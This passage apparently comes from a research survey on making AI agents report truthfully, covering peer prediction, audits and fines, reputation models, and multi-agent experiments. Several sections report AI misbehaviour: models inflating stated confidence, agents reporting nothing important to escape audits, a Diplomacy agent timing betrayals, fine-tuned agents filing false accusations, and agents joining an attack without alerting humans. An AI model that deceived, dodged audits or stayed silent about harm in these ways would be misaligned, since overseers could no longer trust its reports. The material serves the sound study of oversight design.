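Models can also agree on something false without deception. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the answering model gave a mouse running from a coyote as a case of learned behaviour. All three judges accepted this at first and two still accepted it after the adjustments, so the vote was wrong both times. Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent given the right answer, because the judges work separately. But models that have learned from similar data can make the same mistakes without communicating.

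*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors were random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

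Peer prediction rewards these shared mistakes as if they were knowledge. A model that sincerely repeats one is still truthful. But if a model knows both the right answer and the wrong one that most of its peers will choose, it may score higher by giving the wrong one. Like the surname rule, the popular mistake gives models something other than the truth to coordinate on.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

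p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts a quarter of false claims, both accept the same one 6% of the time when their errors are independent and 13% of the time when ρ is 0.36. In one of their tests, the average correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across families. The lower correlation would reduce the 13% in this example only to 11%. In the test itself, pairs from the same family accepted 9.8% of the false claims and mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

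Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask both models about two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the mistake.

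Finding those mistakes requires some outside knowledge. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten language model judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

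## Auditing claims and penalising false ones

A set of trusted answers can reveal errors that agents share, but someone has to check those answers against the facts. Checking every claim usually takes too many resources, so an auditor can check a random sample and penalise the senders of false claims. Economists call this problem costly state verification, a term from a 1979 article by Robert Townsend. In this problem, one party sees the true state, and the other can learn it only by paying for a check.

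### How large the fine has to be

Suppose a lie gains the sender g, the auditor checks each claim with probability a, and a sender caught lying pays a fine F. Lying then earns g − aF on average and telling the truth earns 0, so the truth is at least as good when

aF ≥ g.

In the letter game, a false recommendation gains the professor 1. If the auditor checks 5% of recommendations, the fine has to be at least 20. At exactly 20 the professor is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so a designer would set it slightly higher.

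If the audit happens before the hire, a professor who is caught also loses the hire. Lying then earns (1 − a)g − aF, and the condition becomes a(g + F) ≥ g. This makes little difference when audits are rare, since the required fine is still 19 at an audit rate of 5%. At a rate of 50%, it falls from 2 to 1.

The professor pays the fine for a false letter whether or not the employer acts on it. Recommending a weak candidate therefore leaves the professor worse off even when the employer ignores letters, so audits can make recommendations reliable before the employer starts to trust them.

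### What limits fines and what audits cost

The deterrence condition depends only on the product of a and F, so doubling the fine lets the auditor halve the number of checks. With a fine of just over a million, one audit per million letters would be enough. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove that a higher fine never leaves the auditor worse off in their model.

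Laws and budgets rule out such fines. In Das and colleagues' example, a Virginia driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the full fee, the state has to catch one evader in 21 to deter evasion of a $5 toll, but one in three for a $50 toll. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk study a stricter cap, which *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes as a fraction of the value of the good on offer. If the cap is half the value and a liar who is caught also forfeits the good, the auditor has to check two-thirds of claims.

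A designer can penalise an artificial agent's false claims during training by subtracting any amount from its reward. The agent may no longer receive a reward once training ends, so the penalty then has to take another form, such as the loss of future trust.

Audits also cost money. In the letter game, only recommendations need checking, because the professor never gains by calling a strong candidate weak. If the letters are truthful, one candidate in three gets a recommendation, so auditing 5% of recommendations means checking one candidate in 60. Truthful letters are worth 1/3 per candidate to the employer, so auditing is worthwhile if each check costs less than 20.

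When audits deter professors from lying, the auditor expects truthful letters and is tempted to save money by skipping the checks. A professor who notices can then profit by lying again. The auditor therefore has to commit to the audit rate in advance.

### When audits make mistakes

Suppose the auditor misses a fraction m of the false letters it checks and wrongly flags a fraction e of the true ones. Deterrence now requires a(1 − m)F ≥ g, and the average fine for an honest recommendation is aeF. If the audit rate is 5% and m is 20%, the fine has to rise from 20 to 25. If e is 5%, the average fine for an honest recommendation is then about 0.06, small compared with the gain of 1 from a hire. But if a cautious designer set the fine at 400, that average would rise to 1, and the professor would have no reason to recommend anyone.

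Auditors can limit false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to companies that charge by the token and could gain by overstating how many tokens a model produced. The audit flags a company only when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, which is set so that an honest company has at most a 5% chance of being flagged. In simulations, the actual chance was negligible.

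False alarms do more damage when honest claims attract audits and bring the sender no other benefit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer. To check one part, a program replaces it three times and counts how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its report and this measured share. If the true share is one half, an accurate report is still penalised by an average of 0.25/3, or about 0.08, because three trials give a noisy measurement.

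If an auditor concentrates on the parts that a model reports as important, the model can escape the audit without penalty by reporting nothing as important. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best reports for a simulated agent facing this rule, and it reported 37% of the influences as zero. When the choice of audits did not depend on the report, the agent was always truthful. Reserving 10% of the audit budget for such checks made about 98% of its reports truthful. Language models made the same switch almost every time when a table showed them the expected payoff of each report, but much less often when they had only a description of the audit rule.

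### Claims that nobody can check

If nobody can check a claim, a is zero, so the expected fine is zero however large F is. A professor who fears an audit can replace the checkable statement that a candidate is strong with the claim that no student has ever been more of a pleasure to teach. If the employer hires the candidate because of that claim, the professor gains 1 without risking a fine. The employer can protect itself only by ignoring the claim.

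Better records can make more claims checkable. *QUACK* (2026) introduces a hidden-role game, similar to Among Us, in which the program logs every agent's movements. The log can confirm or refute an agent's claims about where it has been and whom it saw, but not its claims about what it suspected or intended. The researchers used the log to audit agents built on three leading vision-language models over 270 games.

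### Auditing every profitable lie equally

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021) examines which claims an auditor with a limited budget should check. In the paper's model, applicants supply some of the information used to score them, and an agency helps everyone whose score passes a threshold. An applicant caught lying loses the help, which is worth 1, and pays a fine c.

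To minimise what a single liar can gain when everyone else is honest, the agency should audit at the same rate everyone who could have gained by lying. Every lie that lifts an applicant over the threshold is worth the same, so a liar will choose the one the agency is least likely to audit. Shifting audits towards that lie reduces the liar's expected gain until all the rates are equal. The agency can skip reports that must be true and should always audit any that cannot be true.

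If the agency can make 10 checks and 40 reports are suspicious, the audit rate is 25%. Honesty requires a(1 + c) ≥ 1, where a is the audit rate and c is the fine, so the fine has to be at least 3.

The rule can be hard to apply. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the suspicious reports is computationally intractable in general, and that computing how much a liar can still gain is hard even with two applicants. If only the k highest-scoring applicants get help, the value of a lie depends on what everyone else reports, and auditing the top k uniformly is only approximately optimal. With B audits, the most profitable lie can gain up to 1 − (1 + c)B/k more than under the optimal policy, which is 0.5 if B is 10, k is 40 and c is 1.

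### When everyone lies at once

A fixed number of audits deters less when many senders lie together. Suppose 300 professors each write about one candidate, the fine for lying is 20, and the auditor can check five recommendations. If the professors are honest, they recommend 100 candidates, and the audit rate is 5%. If all 300 recommend their candidates and employers still hire them, the rate falls to 1.7% and the expected fine to 1/3. Each professor then gains from lying because the others lie too. Preventing this takes slightly more than 15 checks, whereas about five would be enough if the other professors were honest.

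Das and colleagues guard against this by assuming that senders will settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. In their model, a sender who makes claim k receives pay(k). The auditor checks that claim with probability pₖ and fines a liar pen(k), so a false claim is worth

pay(k) − pₖ pen(k).

Senders tell the truth when honesty earns them a higher payment than the best available lie. Those who would earn less by being honest all make whichever false claim earns the most.

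In one example, half the senders are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the fine for falsely claiming 2 is 4. A sender entitled to 1 expects 2 − 4p from lying, where p is the audit rate, so these senders are honest if p is above 1/4. At exactly 1/4 they are indifferent and might all lie. If they do, the auditor's payoff is 0.25, compared with almost 1.875 when p is just above 1/4. No audit rate is optimal, since the auditor can always do slightly better by lowering p closer to 1/4 without reaching it.

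The main theorems therefore concern policies that come within any chosen margin of the best achievable payoff. An algorithm can find such a policy in a number of steps proportional to m², where m is the number of possible claims. An auditor who doesn't know how many senders are of each type can learn over repeated rounds, and the average shortfall from the best fixed policy's payoff shrinks towards zero.

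Das and colleagues also compare fixed audit rates with adaptive ones, which the auditor sets after seeing how many senders made each claim. If the auditor can buy unlimited checks at a constant price, adaptive rates bring no advantage, provided fines don't rise proportionally faster than payments. If the number of checks is limited, an adaptive auditor can hold some back and use the full number when suspiciously many senders make the highest claim. If even the full number is too small, it is an equilibrium under any policy for everyone to make the highest claim.

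The best policy doesn't always make everyone honest. If nearly all senders are entitled to the highest payment, tolerating a few false claims can be cheaper than auditing many true ones. Das and colleagues assume that audits are always accurate and leave noisy audits to future work.

### Agents that have learned to stay silent

These policies assume that senders work out whether lying benefits them. An agent that learns by trial and reward may keep an old habit even after audits mean it has stopped benefiting from it. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, study this problem in agents that habitually stay silent rather than lie. Their work was partly motivated by an incident in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the transcripts reviewed by the evaluator METR,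 no agent tried to alert humans.

In their game, a team shares a reward for every completed task. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting, but the team then loses the reward. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work. An agent's deterrence is its average cost of silence,

d = c + Fa,

where c is a base cost that it pays for silence even without audits.

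Suppose four agents witness a task worth 1, their combined deterrence is 1.5, and they share a policy that stays silent with probability p. The task goes ahead only if all four stay silent, so the team's average reward is

p⁴ − 1.5p.

Constant silence earns −0.5 and constant reporting earns 0, so the audits make reporting the better policy. But training in small steps will not move a silent team to reporting. If each agent begins to report 1% of the time, the task is stopped about 4% of the time. The team loses 0.04 in reward and avoids only 0.015 in penalties, so training pushes it back towards silence. Training moves the team towards reporting only if p is already below about 0.72. To move a fully silent team, the combined deterrence would have to exceed 4, which is the value of the task multiplied by the number of witnesses.

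Giving the witnesses separate policies makes this easier. The auditor can concentrate on one group of agents until its members do better by reporting, whatever the others do. Their reports stop the tasks they witness, so the other agents no longer gain by staying silent about those tasks and need less deterrence. Casheekar and Tangirala turn this sequence into a condition for choosing where to audit. In one symmetric family of games with k witnesses per task, meeting the condition takes exactly k times as much auditing with a single shared policy as with separate ones.

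They tested the idea on simulated teams of 64 agents with 128 tasks. Each task had four or eight witnesses. The agents were small neural networks that had learned to stay silent before the audits began. A run counted as a recovery if fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones went ahead. The table gives the number of recoveries in 48 runs. The reference budget is enough to meet the condition when witnesses of the same task have separate policies.

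| Audit budget | One shared policy | Separate policies, even audits | Separate policies, audits placed by the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Twice the reference | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Four times | 19 | 21 | 29 |
| Eight times | 35 | 41 | 44 |

Spreading audits evenly works best in Estornell and colleagues' model, where applicants calculate what a lie is worth. Here it deters each group too little for any of them to start reporting. In a further experiment with equal budgets, 99.98% of unsafe tasks went ahead when audits were spread evenly, compared with 57% when they were placed according to the condition. Because 57% is still a high failure rate, the condition is more useful for deciding where to place audits than for deciding how many a real learner needs.

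Giving all the agents in a team with one shared policy the same random draw helped more than any of these placements. The agents then reported or stayed silent together, and all 48 runs recovered at the reference budget. In the earlier example, the team's reward becomes p − 1.5p, which improves with every step towards reporting. But such a team cannot report one task while letting another continue, and the shared draw also changed how the agents explored.

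Fining silence only if the unsafe task goes ahead may also help, and it removes the obstacle in an example with two witnesses. Casheekar and Tangirala did not test this change in their larger simulations. They also assume that the auditor can tell which situations are unsafe and, in most experiments, who witnessed each task. When the auditor designed its audits with the wrong witnesses for a tenth of the tasks, the share of unsafe tasks that went ahead rose from 51% to 66%.

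### Too few penalties to learn from

At first, the silent agents reported only about once in 80,000 decisions. A typical batch of training data therefore had an 82% chance of containing no report of an unsafe task, which left the agents with nothing to learn from. In the runs that Casheekar and Tangirala trained four times as long, the share of unsafe tasks that went ahead fell from 42% to 27% when witnesses had separate policies.

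Rare audits create a similar problem for an agent that lies. If the audit rate is 5% and the fine is 30, a false recommendation earns a professor 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 on average. About 36% of professors will still get through their first 20 lies without an audit. If they learn by keeping a table of estimates, with a learning rate of 0.1, their estimate for lying will by then have reached 0.88, compared with 0 for the truth.

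If an audit catches the next lie, the estimate drops to about −2.1 and the professor almost stops lying. But it still sometimes tries messages at random, and after 11 lies without an audit the estimate is above zero again. An audit rate of 50% with a fine of 3 gives the same average of −0.5, but fewer than one professor in a million would get through 20 lies without an audit.

Raising the fine further may not help much, because the training program that Casheekar and Tangirala used rescales the rewards in each batch and limits the size of each update.

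### Audits of language-model agents

Language models can read an audit rule in their instructions instead of learning it through fines. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models state their confidence in their own contributions, and a coordinator selected the two most confident. When the instructions rewarded selection, stated confidence was 22 percentage points higher than with a neutral request, and 96% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a squared-error score reduced the rise to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

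Their remedy deducts the benefit of being selected, as Boutilier proposed, and charges each agent for the value of any contributions it displaces. It then audits a random sample, including contributions that were not selected, and divides each audited score by the audit probability, as Chen, Kash and colleagues did for randomly chosen actions. Payments therefore vary widely when audits are rare. With a 5% audit rate, a score of 0.8 becomes 16 in one round out of 20 and zero in the others. With six agents, 74% of rounds would have no audit.

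When Zhou and colleagues let the models look up the expected payoff of each report, this remedy reduced the average gap between reported and actual confidence from 0.325 under the squared-error score to 0.014. Boutilier's simpler deduction reduced it slightly further, to 0.007. Because the models could see the expected payoffs, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have learned the same behaviour from occasional large payments.

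Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, audited messages between two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader who proposes deals and a risk manager who approves or rejects them. The trader can attach up to four checkable claims to a proposal, such as whether the deal stays within the risk limit. The manager audits with probability q and may check only some of the claims. If one of four claims is false and the manager checks one at random, the chance of catching it is q/4, so an audit rate of 20% catches 5% of such lies. If a caught trader also loses the deal, the fine must be at least 19 times the gain from lying to deter it.

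In borderline cases, approvals collapsed when the trader sent no claims. When it sent claims, approvals recovered and the manager seldom approved a bad deal. The collapse was partly a result of the manager's rules, which required it to reject borderline proposals without checkable claims. Bad approvals stayed low across different audit rates and incentives to lie, so it is hard to tell how much the audits deterred the trader.

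## Reputation across repeated interaction

An employer who cannot fine a dishonest professor can still refuse to hire that professor's later candidates. A professor who expects to write many more recommendation letters may tell the truth to keep the employer's trust. Whether this works depends on how much the professor values future hires and how often the employer discovers lies.

### When future trust is worth more than a lie

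Suppose the professor writes about one candidate after another. The employer hires the candidates the professor recommends until it catches the professor recommending a weak one, and after that it never believes the professor again. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the professor gives to the next candidate relative to the present one. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next candidate.

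Truthful letters earn the professor an average of 1/3 per candidate, so the employer's continued trust is worth

(δ + δ² + δ³ + …)/3 = δ/(3(1 − δ)).

A false recommendation gains 1 now. If the employer finds out with probability q, the professor loses the value of future trust with that probability. Telling the truth about a weak candidate is at least as good as lying when

qδ/(3(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 3/(3 + q).

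If δ is the chance of another candidate, the professor can expect δ/(1 − δ) more candidates, and this number has to be at least 3/q.

| Share of lies found out (q) | Lowest δ that supports honesty | Expected further candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 3 |
| Half | 6/7, or about 0.86 | 6 |
| One in ten | 0.97 | 30 |
| One in 20 | 0.98 | 60 |

The employer's threat is credible because babbling is always an equilibrium. The two players could therefore babble from the start, so patience makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it.

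If honest professors make mistakes, an employer who never forgives a false letter will eventually stop trusting them too. If one honest recommendation in ten turns out to be wrong, one candidate in 30 gets a mistaken letter, so an honest professor keeps the employer's trust for only about 30 candidates on average. A more forgiving employer would avoid this but would also deter lying less.

For a reinforcement-learning agent, the designer chooses the discount factor δ. An agent trained with MONA, which counts only the immediate reward at each step, effectively has a δ of 0. Its training gives it no incentive to forgo an advantageous lie to preserve later trust unless the overseer's approval rewards doing so.

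### Last letters, new names and large gains

The calculation fails if everyone knows which candidate is the last. The professor then has no future trust to protect and would recommend that candidate regardless, so the employer ignores the letter. This means the second-to-last letter can't affect later hires either, so the employer ignores it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier letter, back to the first, so the employer never hires anyone.

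A professor who can return under a new name escapes the punishment altogether if employers trust newcomers. Employers can restore some of the cost by ignoring every newcomer's first T letters. A professor who is caught and starts again then loses only the hires from that period, so honesty requires

δ(1 − δᵀ)/(3(1 − δ)) ≥ 1

when every lie is found out. With δ at 0.9, the employer has to ignore four letters. Honest newcomers have to wait just as long, which is a real cost where many agents are new.

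A single large gain can also outweigh the value of a good reputation. At δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 3, so a professor who would gain 5 from placing one candidate will lie about that candidate even if discovery is certain. A perfect record on ordinary letters is therefore weak evidence about what the professor will write when much more is at stake.

### Building trust and then spending it

So far the employer has known exactly what the professor wants. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied games of fixed length in which reputation should have no effect, and found that a little doubt about a player's payoffs can make reputation matter.

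In the letter game, for example, suppose there are ten candidates, δ is 0.9 and the employer discovers every lie. The employer thinks the professor is equally likely to be someone who always tells the truth or the usual self-interested professor. Even if a self-interested professor would recommend everyone, on average half of the recommended candidates would be strong, which is just enough for the employer to be willing to hire them.

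A self-interested professor lies about a weak ninth candidate, because the lie gains 1 and keeping trust for the last candidate is worth only 0.9. If the eighth candidate is weak, lying still gains 1, but keeping trust is worth more. The professor can then count on a hire from the ninth candidate, and one time in three that candidate is strong, so trust survives for the tenth. This is worth 1 + 0.9/3 = 1.3, or 1.17 after discounting. The professor therefore tells the truth about the first eight candidates and lies about the first weak one after that.

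Both kinds of professor write the same first eight letters, so the employer cannot use them to tell which kind it is dealing with. The letters are still useful because they are all true.

Sobel (1985) set out the general theory in *A Theory of Credibility*. A sender whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations the sender benefits from exploiting the resulting reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise this literature as typically finding that the sender builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys trust from then on.

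*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose own information is sometimes wrong. Investors cannot tell whether a bad tip was a lie or an honest error, so a dishonest adviser can mislead them repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

### When an honest adviser hides the truth

Sobel, and Benabou and Laroque, assumed that a good adviser always tells the truth. Morris (2001) dropped this assumption in *Political Correctness* and found that concern for reputation can make even a well-meaning adviser lie.

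In Morris's model, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser gets a signal that is usually right. The decision-maker tries to choose a number as close as possible to the state. A good adviser wants the same thing, while a bad one always wants a higher number. The decision-maker then learns the state, updates its opinion of the adviser, and asks for advice on a second decision.

A bad adviser says "1" more often than a good one, so saying "1" looks suspicious even when it is correct. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, the signal is right 75% of the time, a good adviser reports it truthfully and a bad one always says "1". The decision-maker's belief that the adviser is good changes as follows:

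| Advice | True state | Chance that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% |

A good adviser who sees the signal 1 therefore has a reason to say "0". The lie makes the present decision worse, but the decision-maker will take the adviser's next message more seriously. With these numbers, the second decision has to matter about 12 times as much as the first before a good adviser prefers to lie. Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough, the first message conveys no information. Good advisers say "0" so often that the decision-maker learns little from it, and bad advisers then gain little by saying "1".

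In this model, reputation can also make bad advisers exaggerate less, and it helps the decision-maker work out whom to believe later. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm from the good adviser's lies depends on the model's parameter values.

The distortion requires some noise in the adviser's information. If the adviser always knows the state, as the professor does in the letter game, a false message proves dishonesty once the state is revealed, and truth-telling is an equilibrium when the second decision matters enough. Morris also notes that a good adviser who likes telling the truth for its own sake is more likely to separate from a bad one. A designer could give an artificial adviser that preference by adding a small reward for honest reports.

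### A reputation for keeping promises

A reputation for honesty can be more useful than a reputation for always doing the same thing. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, give the example of a firm whose production costs vary. If customers trust the firm, supplying high quality earns it 1 when costs are low and −1 when they are high. Supplying low quality to customers who expected high quality earns it 2. If costs are low three-quarters of the time, a firm known for always supplying high quality averages 0.5, whereas one known for keeping its word can promise high quality only when costs are low and average 0.75.

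Customers see whether a firm kept its earlier promises but not its costs. They don't know whether it always keeps its word or breaks it when that pays. Even a very patient firm may fail to win their trust. If customers suspect that dishonest firms promise high quality more often than honest ones, they won't believe the promise. An honest firm then stops making it, so customers never find out that they were wrong to distrust the firm.

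Fudenberg and colleagues show that a little uncertainty about what the firm can supply removes these bad equilibria. Suppose that 1% of the time the firm can supply only high quality, and another 1% of the time only low quality. An honest firm will then sometimes have to promise high quality, so the promise alone cannot convince customers that the firm is dishonest. Their trust grows each time they doubt a promise and the firm keeps it, so they can doubt an honest firm only a limited number of times. In this example, a patient firm gets a payoff of at least 0.725 in every equilibrium.

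Unlike the professor's letters, which report facts, these promises are about what the firm will do. The result extends to claims about a product's quality if quality depends partly on chance. If the firm's effort completely determines quality, equilibria with low payoffs remain.

### Can reputation replace commitment?

Reputation can support fully truthful letters if the professor is patient enough. It is less good at reproducing the rule a self-interested professor would commit to in advance if they could. That rule recommends every strong candidate and half of the weak ones. The employer is then just willing to hire everyone recommended, and the professor's average payoff is 2/3 per candidate, twice as much as with truthful letters.

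Under this rule, the professor must choose at random whether to recommend each weak candidate. The employer can later see that a candidate was weak, but not whether the professor made the random choice fairly. Without a penalty for recommending weak candidates, the professor would recommend all of them. The penalty has to be large enough to make the professor indifferent between lying and telling the truth about each one. Always telling the truth would then earn the professor as much as following the rule. Since telling the truth earns only 1/3 per candidate, the professor cannot average more than 1/3 this way, however patient they are. This limit helps the employer, because truthful letters are worth 1/3 to it and the professor's preferred rule is worth nothing.

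Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, shows what changes when the employer doesn't know how much the professor dislikes lying. Suppose lying costs the professor nothing, but the employer thinks it might cost them up to c, where c is less than the gain of 1 from a hire. A very patient professor can then average up to

(1/3) [1 + c/(2/3 + c/3)].

This is 0.53 when c is 0.5. As c approaches 1, it approaches 2/3, the same as with commitment. The professor benefits from being mistaken for someone more scrupulous, and repeatedly uses up and rebuilds this reputation. But Pei proves that the professor never follows the random rule at every stage, even when the average payoff is nearly the same. If the employer thinks some professors dislike lying so much that they would never gain from it, the highest payoff can fall again.

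A record of the sender's random choices would make the rule enforceable. Pei describes a proposal by Best and Quigley in which the sender uses a random device whose result is hidden from the current receiver but visible to all later ones. However, the sender has to report the result truthfully, which is against its interest. A platform that generated and published the random numbers itself would avoid this problem.

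### Scores that miss undiscovered lies

Receivers often rely on a score instead of a complete history. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a seller whose score rises when it admits that a product is poor and falls when a buyer discovers a lie. Undiscovered lies leave the score unchanged. If the seller lies about a share u of its poor products and buyers discover a share q of these lies, the score settles around

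(1 − u)/(1 − u + qu).

A seller that lies half the time and is caught in one of every five lies therefore has a score of 83%. A buyer who knows the detection rate q can correct for this by converting the score to odds and multiplying by q. Here the odds of 5 to 1 become 1 to 1, which gives the true honesty rate of 50%.

Against buyers who make this correction, the seller gains nothing by managing its score when the score adjusts slowly. Its best policy is to be always honest or always deceptive. Against buyers who take the score at face value, holding it at one level is at least as good as building it up and then exploiting it. Repeatedly building up and exploiting the score is worthwhile when demand is seasonal, and wide swings are worthwhile when switching between honesty and deception is costly. These results differ from Sobel's pattern partly because Arcaklioglu and Eksin's buyers follow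 a fixed rule and don't try to infer what kind of seller they face.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) tested reputation with artificial agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn, pairs of agents can agree on what to do next. In one version they promise not to attack each other, and in another they specify their exact moves. These agreements are not binding.

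Agents that made and kept agreements won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate. But they were easy to exploit. An agent that assumed they would keep their agreements, and broke its own whenever this looked useful, won two to three times as often as they did.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against broken agreements. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement with them. This greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements but didn't always eliminate it. Other agents went further and retaliated, choosing moves to maximise their own chance of winning minus the offender's. When most players retaliated, agents that broke agreements at every opportunity won less often than the agents that retaliated.

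The researchers then tuned an agent to choose when to break agreements in games against six retaliating opponents. It waited until the gain was large enough and the other players were too weak to punish it.

| | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in wins over retaliating agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
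| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

This agent kept nearly all its agreements and broke the few others late in the game, when they mattered most. It won more than half the games in which it broke one, although part of that success must be because it chose moments when it was already strong. As in the ten-letter example, the share of honest messages is a poor measure of how much harm the dishonest ones do.

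Broken agreements in Diplomacy are easy to detect, because everyone sees the moves. The agents made promises only about their own actions, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would report private facts truthfully. They also forgot each other after every game. Retaliating hurt the agents that did it, and Kramár and colleagues found that agents that kept learning would have some incentive to stop punishing or to start breaking agreements themselves. The researchers suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents could strengthen cooperation.

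### When reputation travels by word of mouth

An agent that has never met the sender has to rely on other agents' opinions of it. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) studies how such opinions spread. Each agent forms opinions of those it observes and averages them with its neighbours' opinions. The training program combines the opinions about each agent into a reputation between −1 and 1, which it adds to that agent's reward.

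In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 agents, those with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while those without them consistently defected. In Harvest, the apple-picking game, reputation more than doubled the average return. Sharing opinions more widely made harvesting more sustainable, but sharing them with everyone also made returns less equal.

*Gossip Agents* tests only cooperation. It assumes that agents pass on their opinions truthfully and leaves false gossip to future work. The reputation bonus is also large, since defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains an agent 1 per round, while a steady cooperator's reputation can be 2 higher than that of an agent that exploits cooperators. The experiment therefore shows that agents respond to a reward for good reputation when the reports about them are honest.

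*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) describes a way to get honest reports. A service provider can first admit a failure and refund the client. If the provider claims that the service was good and the client disagrees, one of them must be lying, so the provider loses reputation and the client pays a small fine. In one equilibrium both are honest, but clients may also tolerate some bad service to avoid the fine. A client that keeps complaining can build its own reputation for honesty, after which the provider does better to stop cheating. This limits how much false feedback the system can contain.

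### False accusations

Competing agents have a stronger reason to lie about each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, ran simulations in which language-model agents could report one another for breaking rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. The agents marketed products on social media, competed to provide a chatbot service, or shared a fishery. In the main test, half of the agents ran on a model the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting rivals.

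At first, any report immediately removed the accused agent. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, apparently because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for the others.

Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reputation as a reporter. If v of its reports have proved valid and f false, its reputation is

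(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and a small language model checks the accused once this score reaches 2/3. An agent that files many false reports therefore loses influence, but it can limit this loss by mixing in true reports. With one true report for every two false ones, its reputation never falls below 1/3, so two of its accusations are enough to trigger a check.

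To prevent this, Ye and Steinhardt made each false report count more than the one before. The first adds k to the denominator, the second adds 2k, and so on:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

An agent that has made 10 valid reports and 20 false ones has a reputation of 0.36 under the original formula. Under the escalating formula with k at 3, its reputation is 0.02, and it would need to make 36 accusations to trigger a check by itself.

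They compared these rules with two simpler ones. One checks every report, and the other also removes the reporter if the check fails. The table gives the rules' scores with the badly trained agents. A score of 1 means that a rule removes good and bad agents indiscriminately, and higher scores are better.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every accused agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
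| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reputation with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Across 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, the escalating penalty beat the simpler reputation rule in 10 and came first or second among all five rules in 11. It was not the best defence against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the reporting system. In the chatbot simulation, it scored 1.83 against such agents, while removing false accusers scored 6.83. Removal works quickly when abuse is blatant, but it also removes good agents that make an honest mistake or that the checking model misjudges.

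The escalating penalty has a similar problem over longer periods. An honest agent that is right in 90% of its reports has a reputation of 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000, because the penalties grow faster than the credit for valid reports. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, which was too short for this to have much effect. A longer-running system would need to stop counting old mistakes eventually, which would also let dishonest agents recover their reputations.

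## Committing in advance to a rule for what is disclosed

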